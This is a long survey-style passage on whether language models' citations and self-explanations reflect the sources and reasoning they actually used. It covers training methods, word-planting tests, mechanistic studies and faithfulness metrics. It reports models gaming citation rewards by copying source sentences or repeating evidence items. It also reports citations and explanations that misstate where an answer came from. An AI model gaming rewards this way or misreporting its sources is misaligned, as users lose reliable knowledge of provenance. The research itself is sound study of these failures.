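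### LongCite: inline citations learned from matching

Few people would mark evidence in thousands of documents as long as a book, so Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4 produce the training data for LongCite:

1. GLM-4 reads a document, makes up a question about it, and answers the question without citations.
2. A search tool uses each sentence of the answer to fetch chunks of 128 tokens from the document. GLM-4 then adds citations to these chunks.
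3. GLM-4 rereads each cited chunk with its neighbours and picks out the supporting sentences.
4. A filter discards any answer in which fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation.

The four-step pipeline produced 44,600 examples, with documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used them to train two models, with eight and nine billion parameters, that write an answer and cite ranges of sentences, such as [6-8], in one pass. The models' citation F1 scores were 72.0 and 69.2, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o and 65.8 for the pipeline. These scores probably understate the quality of the citations. In a smaller check, people gave the eight-billion-parameter model 82.6, while GPT-4o gave it 67.4, partly because GPT-4o marked down cited sentences containing words with unclear referents, such as "he" or "our method".

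LongCite writes its citations inline, but it was trained on citations that GLM-4 had added to finished answers. It therefore learns to cite what a matching procedure would have found. Step 4 filters out answers with few citations, on the assumption that they came from parametric memory. That may be a sensible way to remove bad examples, but answers with many citations could also have come from memory.

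Training with citations also improved the answers. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for a version trained on the same questions and answers with the citations removed. After comparing responses by hand, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model uses the citation numbers it has already written to keep track of which parts of the document it has covered. If so, a citation can influence the statements that follow it.

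### SelfCite: deletion as a training signal

Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite's eight-billion model and trained it with a reward based on ablation. For a statement $r$ with cited sentences $E$ from a context $C$, they compute two quantities:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The drop is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. The hold is sufficiency on the same scale with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. When the two are added, the probability with the full context cancels out:

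$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

With the invented Harwick probabilities, the reward works out as follows:

| Answer | Cited sentences | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | S3 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| June 2023 | S3 and S4 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| June 2023 | S5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.89 |
| June 2023 | All five | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
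| March 2022 | S2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| March 2022 | S1 and S2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.77 |

Because the reward depends on whole sets of sentences, it handles the two cases that simpler tests get wrong. It is high for S3 and S4 together, where either is enough, and for S1 and S2 together, where both are needed. It is also high for the sentences that led to the wrong answer, which would not be true of a reward for support. But citing the entire text gets the same reward as citing S3 and S4, so the method needs another way to keep the highlights short.

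Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. The simpler one, best-of-N sampling, requires no training:

1. The model writes an answer with citations as usual.
2. For each statement, it generates ten alternative citations. After removal of duplicates, about five remain on average.
3. The system discards any alternative that covers more than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.
4. It computes the reward for each of the rest, which takes two runs of the model, and keeps the best. The statements stay the same.

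To avoid these extra runs, the researchers trained the model to write the better citations directly. They took 2,000 documents with questions and paired each original answer with the version with improved citations. They then used a method called SimPO, which adjusts the model's weights to make the improved version more probable relative to the original.

The improved citations tended to be slightly longer, and a model can learn to imitate their length instead of learning which sentences to cite. Chuang and colleagues therefore added random nearby sentences to the original citations until both versions cited the same number of sentences. With this step, F1 on HotpotQA rose from 64.1 to 71.5. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5 and the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens. When they used 8,000 training examples, citations again grew too long, reaching 195 tokens, and F1 was 64.4.

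The table shows the averages over five datasets, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

| System | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite, eight billion parameters (rerun) | 73.8 | 84 |
| With best-of-N sampling | 77.5 | 93 |
| With SimPO training | 77.9 | 106 |
| With both | 79.1 | 95 |
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 | 101 |
| Claude's citation feature, early 2025 | 81.3 | 89 |

The full method gained 5.3 points, and SimPO training barely changed the answers' correctness. Both halves of the reward helped. On HotpotQA, choosing among the alternatives by the drop alone gave an F1 of 66.6, by the hold alone 67.0, and by their sum 68.8.

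These figures measure support, but the reward measures influence. Chuang and colleagues say that SelfCite teaches a model contributive attribution, but a higher F1 can't confirm that. ContextCite's lower score also doesn't show that it is worse at finding causes, because it explained answers from a different model and because GPT-4o's grading would lower its score for correctly naming S1 and S2 as the source of "March 2022". A second experiment suggests that influence and support mostly coincide on these datasets. Chuang and colleagues trained an ordinary Llama model to cite using 11,000 examples labelled by ContextCite, then applied both SelfCite steps. Its F1 rose from 65.7 to 71.5 without any labels for support.

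Best-of-N sampling can only choose among the citations the model proposes. If none includes both S3 and S4, the reward can't show that the pair matters. And if the model can produce the date from its training alone, every candidate citation scores near zero, but the procedure still keeps one. After SimPO training, a citation is the model's prediction of what deletion would show. Users with access to the probabilities could check this prediction with two further runs, one without the cited sentences and one with only those sentences.

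### C²-Cite and newer rewards

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, changed how the model represents a citation. Their system cites whole documents. Normally, a mark such as "[2]" has the same internal representation whatever document 2 contains. C²-Cite replaces it with the average of the representations of the document's tokens, $\mathbf{c}_i$. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be a citation. If so, the system transforms the current hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ and compares it with every document:

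$$p(\text{cite document } i) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{c}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{c}_j \cdot \mathbf{z}}}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

The training also pushes the model to attend to earlier citation marks when it generates later words. With Llama-3-8B, citation F1 averaged 53.2 across the three ALCE datasets, compared with 50.3 for the best earlier method and 32.8 for ordinary training on the same examples. Replacing the document averages with ordinary marks cut F1 on one dataset from 75.3 to 48.8.

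C²-Cite in effect matches statements to documents while the model writes. The comparison uses the hidden state behind the answer, which a separate program doesn't have, so the citations could be faithful. But the model is trained to reproduce the citations in its examples, and the training doesn't check whether a cited document affected the statement. The extra attention to citation marks may make them influence later text, but it doesn't show where the statement before the mark came from.

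Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training favours those with the highest reward, also mostly rewards citations that support the claims. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system that writes research reports, uses a language model to judge whether each claim's citations support it fully, partially or not at all. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that trained models exploit such rewards by copying sentences from the sources, since a copied sentence is always supported. Other systems reward only correct answers. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that their training has no term for whether the cited passage produced the statement, so the model is not penalised for citing the wrong one.

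Two methods come closer to rewarding models for using the evidence they cite. *REFACT* (2026) trains models to restate facts from a long text as they reason. One reward checks that a cited fact can be traced to the source, and another checks that the cited content is enough to answer the question. Adding the second reward gave the best average results for models of four and eight billion parameters. *GLoC-EHR* (2026), which answers questions about patients from their medical records, removes everything from a response except its list of evidence and trains the model to reach the correct answer from that list. An earlier version gave credit for every supported item on the list, and the model learned to repeat items. Responses with ten or more duplicates earned an average reward of 0.63, compared with 0.15 for those with fewer than three.

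Both methods test whether the evidence is sufficient for an answer, which is only half of SelfCite's reward. A model that can already answer without the evidence could list evidence that fits its answer and still score well.

### Commercial citation features

The current documentation for Anthropic's *Citations* describes an inline method in which Claude receives the document's sentences together with the question. Developers can also supply their own blocks, such as one for each turn in a transcript, which the service leaves unchanged. Claude writes its citations in a compact internal format, and software converts them into the exact source text and its location. The location is a range of characters for plain text, pages for a PDF, or blocks for custom content.

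The software copies the quotation from the document, so Claude can't misquote it. Anthropic says the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. It also describes them as supporting Claude's claims, but it guarantees only the pointers. It doesn't promise that Claude will cite anything, either. In its instructions for extracting data, Anthropic tells developers to check that every field has a citation, and warns that a request for only JSON, a data format, may return few or none.

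Some text can influence an answer but can't be highlighted. Developers can attach a title and background notes to a document, and Claude reads both but can't cite them. If the notes for the Harwick text gave the reopening date, Claude could take it from there but could cite only S3 and S4. The sentence splitting can also fail. When Chuang and colleagues tested the feature in early 2025, it didn't divide Chinese text properly and returned citations of about 800 tokens, so they split the text themselves.

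Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, marks phrases in the answer. In an example from Cohere's *RAG Citations*, the service returns the phrase "Emperor penguins", its start and end positions in the answer, and the document that supports it. The citation points to a whole snippet, so a developer who wants to highlight single sentences in the source would have to supply each sentence as a separate document.

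The model card in Microsoft's *Cohere Command R* describes two citation modes that developers can choose between for one of Cohere's models, "accurate" and "fast". In accurate mode, the model first predicts which documents are relevant, then which ones it will cite, then writes the answer, and finally inserts the citations. In fast mode, it writes the citations along with the answer. Naming the documents first in accurate mode could steer the answer towards them, but the model can still read the others, and it matches phrases to documents only after it has written the answer.

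Cohere's *Basic RAG* nevertheless tells developers that the citations show which words in the sources "were used to generate the final answer". This is a causal claim, and neither mode includes a step that tests it.

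## Did the model use the sentences it cites?

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, uses the passages it cites. They reasoned that if the model cites a passage because it used that passage, it shouldn't cite another one just because a few words match.

### Words planted in another passage

The experiment has three steps:

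1. Command R+ answers a question from five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens each. It attaches citations to short phrases such as "Emperor penguin", usually two to four tokens long.
2. The researchers paste one of these phrases onto the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for it.
3. The model answers the question again, and they check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

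Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

These rates exclude the cases, about a third, in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. Counting every attempt would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%. Wallat and colleagues measured how often a planted phrase leads to a citation, which is narrower than their conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness.

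They also didn't check how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan included this control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to another passage.

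In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film, and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

To find out how much of the effect comes from the planted words, they subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage without them:

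$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original context, and the model always picks the most probable token, so it repeats its original answer with its original citations. For passages swapped in from other questions, the researchers had to measure the second term. Without planted words, the models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

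The table shows the attributable rates for the Qwen model. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text.

| Dataset | Retrieved passage, not cited before | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the planting, all of the answers cited these passages somewhere, because the researchers had picked the passages for that reason. The 79% to 90% citation rate after the planting is therefore not evidence that the planting caused the citations. When the researchers looked only at the sentence that supplied the planted words, the rate attributable to the planting was 11% to 20%.

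### Why the two studies differ

The control doesn't explain the gap between 57% and 14%, because it subtracts nothing from the 14%. Leaving out answers without the phrase explains some of the gap, but even 36% is far more than 14%.

Several other differences probably contributed. Command R+ can attach more than one document to a phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and keep its original citation, whereas Qwen could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original. Command R+ had also judged the passages in the 57% group relevant. The phrases pasted for Command R+ were exactly those it had cited, while Khan and Bhuyan's rule could cut a sentence at an odd point, as it did with "Heath Ledger plays the". Neither study changed these features one at a time, so their results don't show which matters most. Qwen's rate also varied fivefold between datasets, which is a good reason not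 to quote any single figure as a property of a model.

### What a moved citation proves

In the Joker example, the second citation is almost certainly unfaithful. The cartoon summary didn't state who played the Joker in the film, and the model had given the same answer before anyone altered the summary. But the first citation may have been faithful. The model could have taken the name from the passage about Ledger both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time.

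A citation that doesn't move is also inconclusive, because a model could recall Ledger's name from training, always cite the passage with the best support, and pass this test every time without having used any passage. The 14% therefore doesn't set a lower or upper limit on the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary use. It shows how easily matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, which is a good reason not to treat a citation as proof of where an answer came from.

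Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more charitable reading. They had told the model to use only the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions. They haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits. It seems weak for a fragment like "Heath Ledger plays the", but stronger for one that contains a whole fact. For example, if someone added "bridge reopened June 2023" to the end of S5, the Harwick sentence about the Saturday market, S5 would give a reader some support for the date.

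Testing whether the original citation was faithful requires changing the passage it points to. Wallat and colleagues propose altering the relevant facts in a cited document. If the citation is faithful, the model should then change its statement or draw on other evidence. However, they ran only the experiment that plants extra text, and they point out that it assumes this text doesn't change where the model gets its answer.

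### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which are models trained with reinforcement learning to run searches and answer questions. All three started from the same Qwen model, and their training rewarded correct answers but not faithful citations.

The agents followed planted words about as often as the original model. Across four datasets, the differences ranged from 1.6 percentage points better to 4.3 points worse. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it rules out a big improvement but not a small one.

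However, the researchers switched off the agents' searches to give every model the same passages, and asked for a citation format that the agents hadn't been trained on. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the questions in one dataset, compared with 37% for the original model. An agent that chooses its own searches might cite differently.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training by penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. That might help, but they always put the words at the end of a passage. A model could learn to ignore stray fragments there without learning to cite the sentences it used.

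### Inside the decision to cite

These experiments observe only what goes into a model and what comes out. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internal signals of Llama-3.1-8B to see what leads a model to cite a document. The researchers asked the model each simple factual question twice, once with a relevant document, such as the single sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They instructed it to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

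After writing "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model either opens a citation with a square bracket or ends the sentence with a full stop. Let $D$ be the logarithm of the bracket's probability divided by the full stop's probability. The researchers used activation patching to copy internal signals from one run into the other, and measured how far $D$ moved:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

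A score of 1 means the copied signal fully restores the tendency to cite, and a score of 0 means it has no effect. The researchers also copied signals in the opposite direction to see which ones the model needs.

Changing the model's internal signal at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The name also appears in the relevant document. The question has the same wording in both runs, but the signal at "Uganda" differs because by then the model has processed a different document. Van Dort and Heuss think the signal marks the name as one that has already appeared in the document.

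Many parts of the middle layers then contribute to the model's tendency to cite. Disrupting a single attention head could remove more than 60% of this tendency, but restoring a single part typically brought back only 10% to 30%. The model apparently starts a citation only when several conditions hold at once.

The signal at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important, although signals from earlier words do combine there in the later layers. Van Dort and Heuss had expected it to be, since a faithful citation should depend on how the model arrived at its answer. They conclude that the model may cite largely by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. This fits the Joker example, where adding Ledger's name to a cartoon summary was enough to make the model cite it.

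Their design makes that conclusion less certain. The unrelated sentence usually concerns a different subject, so a repeated name is the most obvious difference between the two runs. A model that checked whether the document answered the question would also have to detect that both mention Uganda. A document such as "Uganda borders Lake Victoria" would separate the two explanations, because it repeats the name without giving the answer. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced "Kampala", so they can't tell how far the two processes overlap.

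They next changed the strength of the parts they had identified. Strengthening them by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with hardly any effect on its answers. Weakening other parts to 60% of their normal strength removed nine of 13 citations that shouldn't have been there. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents, strengthening raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

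In the one-document test, strengthening a signal can make the model add a citation without changing its answer, which is some evidence that answering and citing are partly separate processes. This doesn't make the citations more faithful, because if the model recalled "Kampala" from training, making it write "[1]" doesn't change where the answer came from.

The study covers one small model, mostly with one-sentence documents. It tests whether the model will cite the only document it has. A reader who sees a highlight in a long text would more often want to know why the model picked one sentence rather than another, and that choice may involve other parts of the network.

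### Asking the model which words mattered

Researchers have also tested highlights that a model gives on request after it has answered. These studies look at highlighted single words in classification tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about highlighted sentences and written answers.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked models to list the words that mattered most for a label. They masked those words and counted how often the model's label changed. They repeated this with words chosen by attention and gradients, words chosen at random, and words that people had marked as evidence.

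At first, the test hardly worked on two of the three tasks. Some models were so poor at these tasks that they gave nearly every text the same label. Masking the whole text changed less than 2% of the labels from Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, so no highlight could have scored well. The researchers therefore gave the models extra training on each task.

The table shows how often the label changed in two settings. In the first, the models had extra training and decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the second, they had no extra training and identified a medical occupation from a short biography, which they could do with 83% to 90% accuracy.

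| Setting | Model | Model's own words | Gradient × input | Random words | Words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, after training | Mistral-7B | 16.3% | 41.3% | 27.0% | 50.0% |
| Sentence pairs, after training | Llama-2-7B | 33.0% | 46.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Sentence pairs, after training | Llama-3-8B | 22.3% | 46.0% | 28.3% | 51.0% |
| Biographies, before training | Mistral-7B | 19.3% | 28.4% | 5.5% | 44.0% |
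| Biographies, before training | Llama-2-7B | 20.6% | 37.4% | 15.9% | 50.5% |
| Biographies, before training | Llama-3-8B | 36.9% | 28.8% | 4.5% | 40.5% |

After the extra training, gradients did better than the words the models listed on every task. On sentence pairs, two of the models did worse than random choice. This may be partly because they sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so the researchers had less to mask.

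Results were better on the biographies, where all three models did better than chance without extra training and Llama-3's own words did better than the gradients. The training that made the test usable may also have made some models worse at explaining themselves. On sentence pairs, the F1 score between Llama-3's words and those people had marked fell from 43 to 30 after training. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that gradients and attention are more faithful than asking the model. Their figures support this for gradients in models with extra training, but not always for attention, and not for models in general.

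Brandl and Eberle (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*. They tested four models, without extra training, on film reviews in three languages and on news articles about forced labour. They compared the words the models picked to explain their answers with words chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a prediction back through the layers to the input. Masking either set lowered the probability of the answer by similar amounts overall.

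That comparison may make the models look better than they are. When the researchers investigated why masking the traced words had so little effect, they found that the method often gave its highest scores to the task instructions rather than the review or article. They also requested explanations only for correct answers, so the study can't show how well models explain their mistakes. Without a limit on the number of words, the models marked about 80% of a review, compared with about 30% for people.

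The words the models chose themselves resembled those the human annotators chose. On English film reviews, three of the models agreed with the annotators with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. For most models, agreement between the traced words and the annotators' choices was close to zero.

In both studies, the words people marked influenced the models about as much as the words from the other methods, and often more. The annotators knew nothing about the models, so a model could do well on these tests just by listing the words a person would mark. A good score shows that the words influenced the model, but not that the model has any special knowledge of its own processing. This distinction matters when a model relies on something no person would think to mark.

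### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The best evidence for models' accounts of themselves comes from prose explanations, which don't mark any source text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. One question describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The model answers and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a real record that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age, and predicts the first model's answer to it. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. The main score is the share of the possible improvement that the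 explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of its errors, and the score is 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

An explanation could help simply because it sounds sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, the score was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. The consistent advantage suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself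 that another model's explanations lack. Still, explanations from a model with no access to the first one's processing provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Explanations could also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The average score was 6% on moral dilemmas and 43% on questions about diabetes.

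These results don't carry over directly to highlights, because a highlight on S3 doesn't give an observer a rule to apply to new cases, as "I avoid active measures" does. One could still adapt the test by showing an observer the highlighted sentences, changing the date in S3, and asking the observer to predict the model's new answer. If the highlight is faithful, it should make that prediction easier.

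### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

SelfCite uses deletion to train a model to cite sentences. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tried something similar with single words in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a placeholder to find the word that most affected the model's confidence in its label, which might be "hate" in "I hate waking up early". They then trained the model to name that word when asked what had mattered most.

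They trained two versions of Tulu-2, which is based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When the larger model classified the sentiment of social media posts, the share of chosen words whose removal changed the label rose from 14.0% before training to 25.5% after. This improvement is bigger than it looks, because even the words found by testing every word changed the label only about 30% of the time in a sample of the training data. Removing one word often isn't enough to change the label. Training also helped the larger model on the two other tasks, while the smaller model improved on one and got worse on the other.

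Doi and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned something general. After the larger model was trained on single words, it was asked to list several, and removing them changed the label 43.5% of the time, up from 23.4%. Training on sentiment alone led to small gains on the other tasks. But the researchers used word removal both to create the training examples and to score the results, so the gains show that a model can learn to predict the outcome of that test. They are weaker evidence about whether it can report other influences.

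Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, work with prose explanations. They insert something into a question, such as the word "secretly" or the claim that the user's teacher favours option A, and check whether the model's answer changes. The explanation should mention the insertion if and only if the answer changes. They use reinforcement learning to reward the model when its explanation meets this standard.

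The score is the correlation, over many examples, between an insertion's influence on the answer and whether the model mentions it. Suppose 100 insertions changed the answer and 100 didn't. A model that mentions 80 of the first group and 20 of the second scores 0.6, while a model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores zero.

Training with inserted words raised the score from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The paper reports higher scores for inserted opinions, but it gives the same two numbers for a different experiment, so at least one pair may be a mistake. In that experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but still didn't mention the influence when they explained their answers.

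The models also learned a fairly narrow skill. Llama trained on inserted words scored only 0.18 on inserted opinions, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the models' answers, and they didn't update the record. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models' answers shifting to match the old record, and not from better explanations.

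### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests of this kind rest on assumptions that don't hold for explanations a model gives of itself. A model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and a tiny change in the prompt, such as a missing comma, can change its output. It may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the text, in which case deleting the supposedly important words changes nothing.

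Randomness and sensitivity to small changes are real problems, but researchers can reduce both. They can recompute the probability of a fixed answer, as the deletion methods do, or repeat each test many times. To check whether any small change would have had the same effect, they can compare the effect of changing the highlighted words with that of changing random ones, as Fayyaz and colleagues did. The argument about memory is more a criticism of the explanation than of the test. If a model highlights S3 but gives the same answer when nothing in the context states the date, the test has correctly shown that the answer didn't depend on S3. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that one can read such a result as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

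They also doubt that a model can report on its own processing at all, because it produces the explanation in the same way as the answer and has no separate record of how it reached that answer. This seems too strong, since within one conversation the hidden states from the answer are still available when the model writes its explanation. Mayne and colleagues also found a small but consistent advantage for models that explain their own answers.

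Researchers can instead compare an explanation with those hidden states. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that need an intermediate step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. If the explanation names Ingmar Bergman, they check whether "Ingmar Bergman" also appears in the model's hidden states as it answers. For Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google, they found the named step in 69% of the cases where the answer was right and 60% where it was wrong. This method avoids deleting text, but finding a name in the hidden states doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer.

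Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions. They still want explanations to be faithful, since they agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

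## Can highlights separate what the model read from what it already knew?

Suppose S4 is missing from the Harwick text, so only S3 gives the date of the reopening, but the model also learned the date in training. The model assigns "June 2023" a probability of 0.95 with S3 in the context and 0.93 without it. A deletion method therefore gives S3 a score close to zero, and a system that highlights high-scoring sentences leaves it unmarked. The score could be this low whether the model copied the date from S3 or ignored the text and recalled it.

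Real examples are hard to interpret for the same reason. In one from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B is given an article about the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin and outputs that he represented the Liberal Party. ContextCite's highest sentence score is 0.04, compared with 1.82 for a question about a musician and 34.3 for a news summary. The answer may have come from the model's training. But an article about a politician probably names his party several times, so removing a few mentions wouldn't affect the answer either. Running the question without the article would help distinguish these two possibilities.

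### Contexts that contradict the model's memory

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by using only contexts that contradict what the model learned. The journal *Computational Linguistics* accepted the paper in March 2026.

Researchers first ask the model each question without any context. For example, a model answers "Newport" when asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. They then add a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. If it still answers "Newport", it used its memory. The researchers can therefore tell from the answer which source the model used, and check whether a highlight indicates the same source.

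They do this in four scenarios:

| Scenario | Context for the Newport County question |
|---|---|
| Conflicting | A passage that places the club in Ankara |
| Irrelevant | A passage about a wrestling company based in Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | Two passages, one placing the club in Ankara and one in Calgary |
| Mixed | The Santiago passage, then the Ankara passage |

The questions come from four datasets, called World Capital, CounterFact, Fakepedia and ConflictQA. The five models have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models. Three of the four highlighting methods are standard ones:

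- Feature ablation replaces each token in turn with a blank placeholder and measures how much the answer's score falls.
- Integrated gradients starts from an input made entirely of placeholders, moves towards the real input in ten steps, and averages the gradients along the way.
- The attention method takes the weights of one head in the last layer, the one most closely aligned with the answer.

### How MechLight works

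The fourth method, Sun and colleagues' two-stage MechLight, also uses the attention weights of a single head but chooses the head differently.

In the first stage, it looks for the head that did most to favour the model's answer over the rival answer. Each head adds a list of numbers $r^{(\ell,h)}$ to the hidden state from which the model predicts its next token. Every token $a$ in the vocabulary has its own list, $W_a$, and multiplying the two lists together gives the amount that the head adds directly to that token's score. For a model that answered "Ankara", the head's rating is

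$$S^{(\ell,h)} = W_{\text{Ankara}} \cdot r^{(\ell,h)} - W_{\text{Newport}} \cdot r^{(\ell,h)}$$

Suppose one head adds 3.0 to "Ankara" and 2.9 to "Newport", while another adds 2.0 and 0.5. Their ratings are 0.1 and 1.5, so MechLight picks the second head, which adds less to "Ankara" but separates the two answers better. If the model had answered "Newport", MechLight would pick the head that most favoured "Newport".

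In the second stage, MechLight uses the chosen head's attention weights when the model answers as the highlight scores. If that head puts most of its weight on "Ankara" in the passage, MechLight highlights "Ankara".

The rating counts only what a head adds directly, and later layers may cancel it. The method also requires the rival answer, which ordinary users rarely know. When the text and the model's memory give the same answer, there is no rival, so the two terms in the formula are identical, every head gets a rating of zero, and MechLight has no basis for choosing one. As it stands, it can't be used for the Harwick example at the start of this section.

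### What the highlights revealed

The main test asks how well someone could guess the source of an answer from the scores of the five top-ranked context tokens. Let $Y$ be the source and $X$ the five scores. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about $Y$ that disappears once $X$ is known:

$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

If half the answers come from the context, a guess that is right 76% of the time would give a reduction of roughly 20%.

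The table shows typical results for a single contradicting passage. The last column is the average 1/rank of the answer word over cases where the model took its answer from the passage. A value of 0.33 corresponds to about third place.

| Method | Uncertainty removed | Score for locating the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | About 9% | 0.310 |
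| Attention | About 9% | 0.147 |

When there were two passages, the task was to tell which one the model had used. MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty, compared with 17.9% for feature ablation. MechLight was the best method overall, though feature ablation did slightly better when there was one contradicting passage.

Integrated gradients ranked the answer word almost as high as MechLight did, but it gave little indication of whether the model had used the passage. A highlight on "Ankara" beside the answer "Ankara" doesn't by itself show that the model relied on that word, even if it looks convincing.

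The percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the methods. According to the paper's appendix, the calculation takes each example's five nearest neighbours and treats the proportions of context and memory answers among them as probabilities. Five neighbours often lean one way by chance, so if the dataset had equal numbers of context and memory answers, even random scores would appear to remove about 17% of the uncertainty. The two weakest methods scored below 17%, which suggests that the actual calculation differed from the one described. A second measure, which tests predictions on examples the predictor hasn't yet seen, gave a similar ranking.

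### Longer contexts and position biases

All four methods got worse at finding the answer word as the context grew, and on ConflictQA they struggled to place it among the top ten tokens. The paper gives average context lengths of 38 for World Capital and 593 for ConflictQA without naming a unit. These are almost certainly characters, since a typical World Capital context is "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta". The ConflictQA contexts were therefore about a paragraph each, far shorter than a contract or a report.

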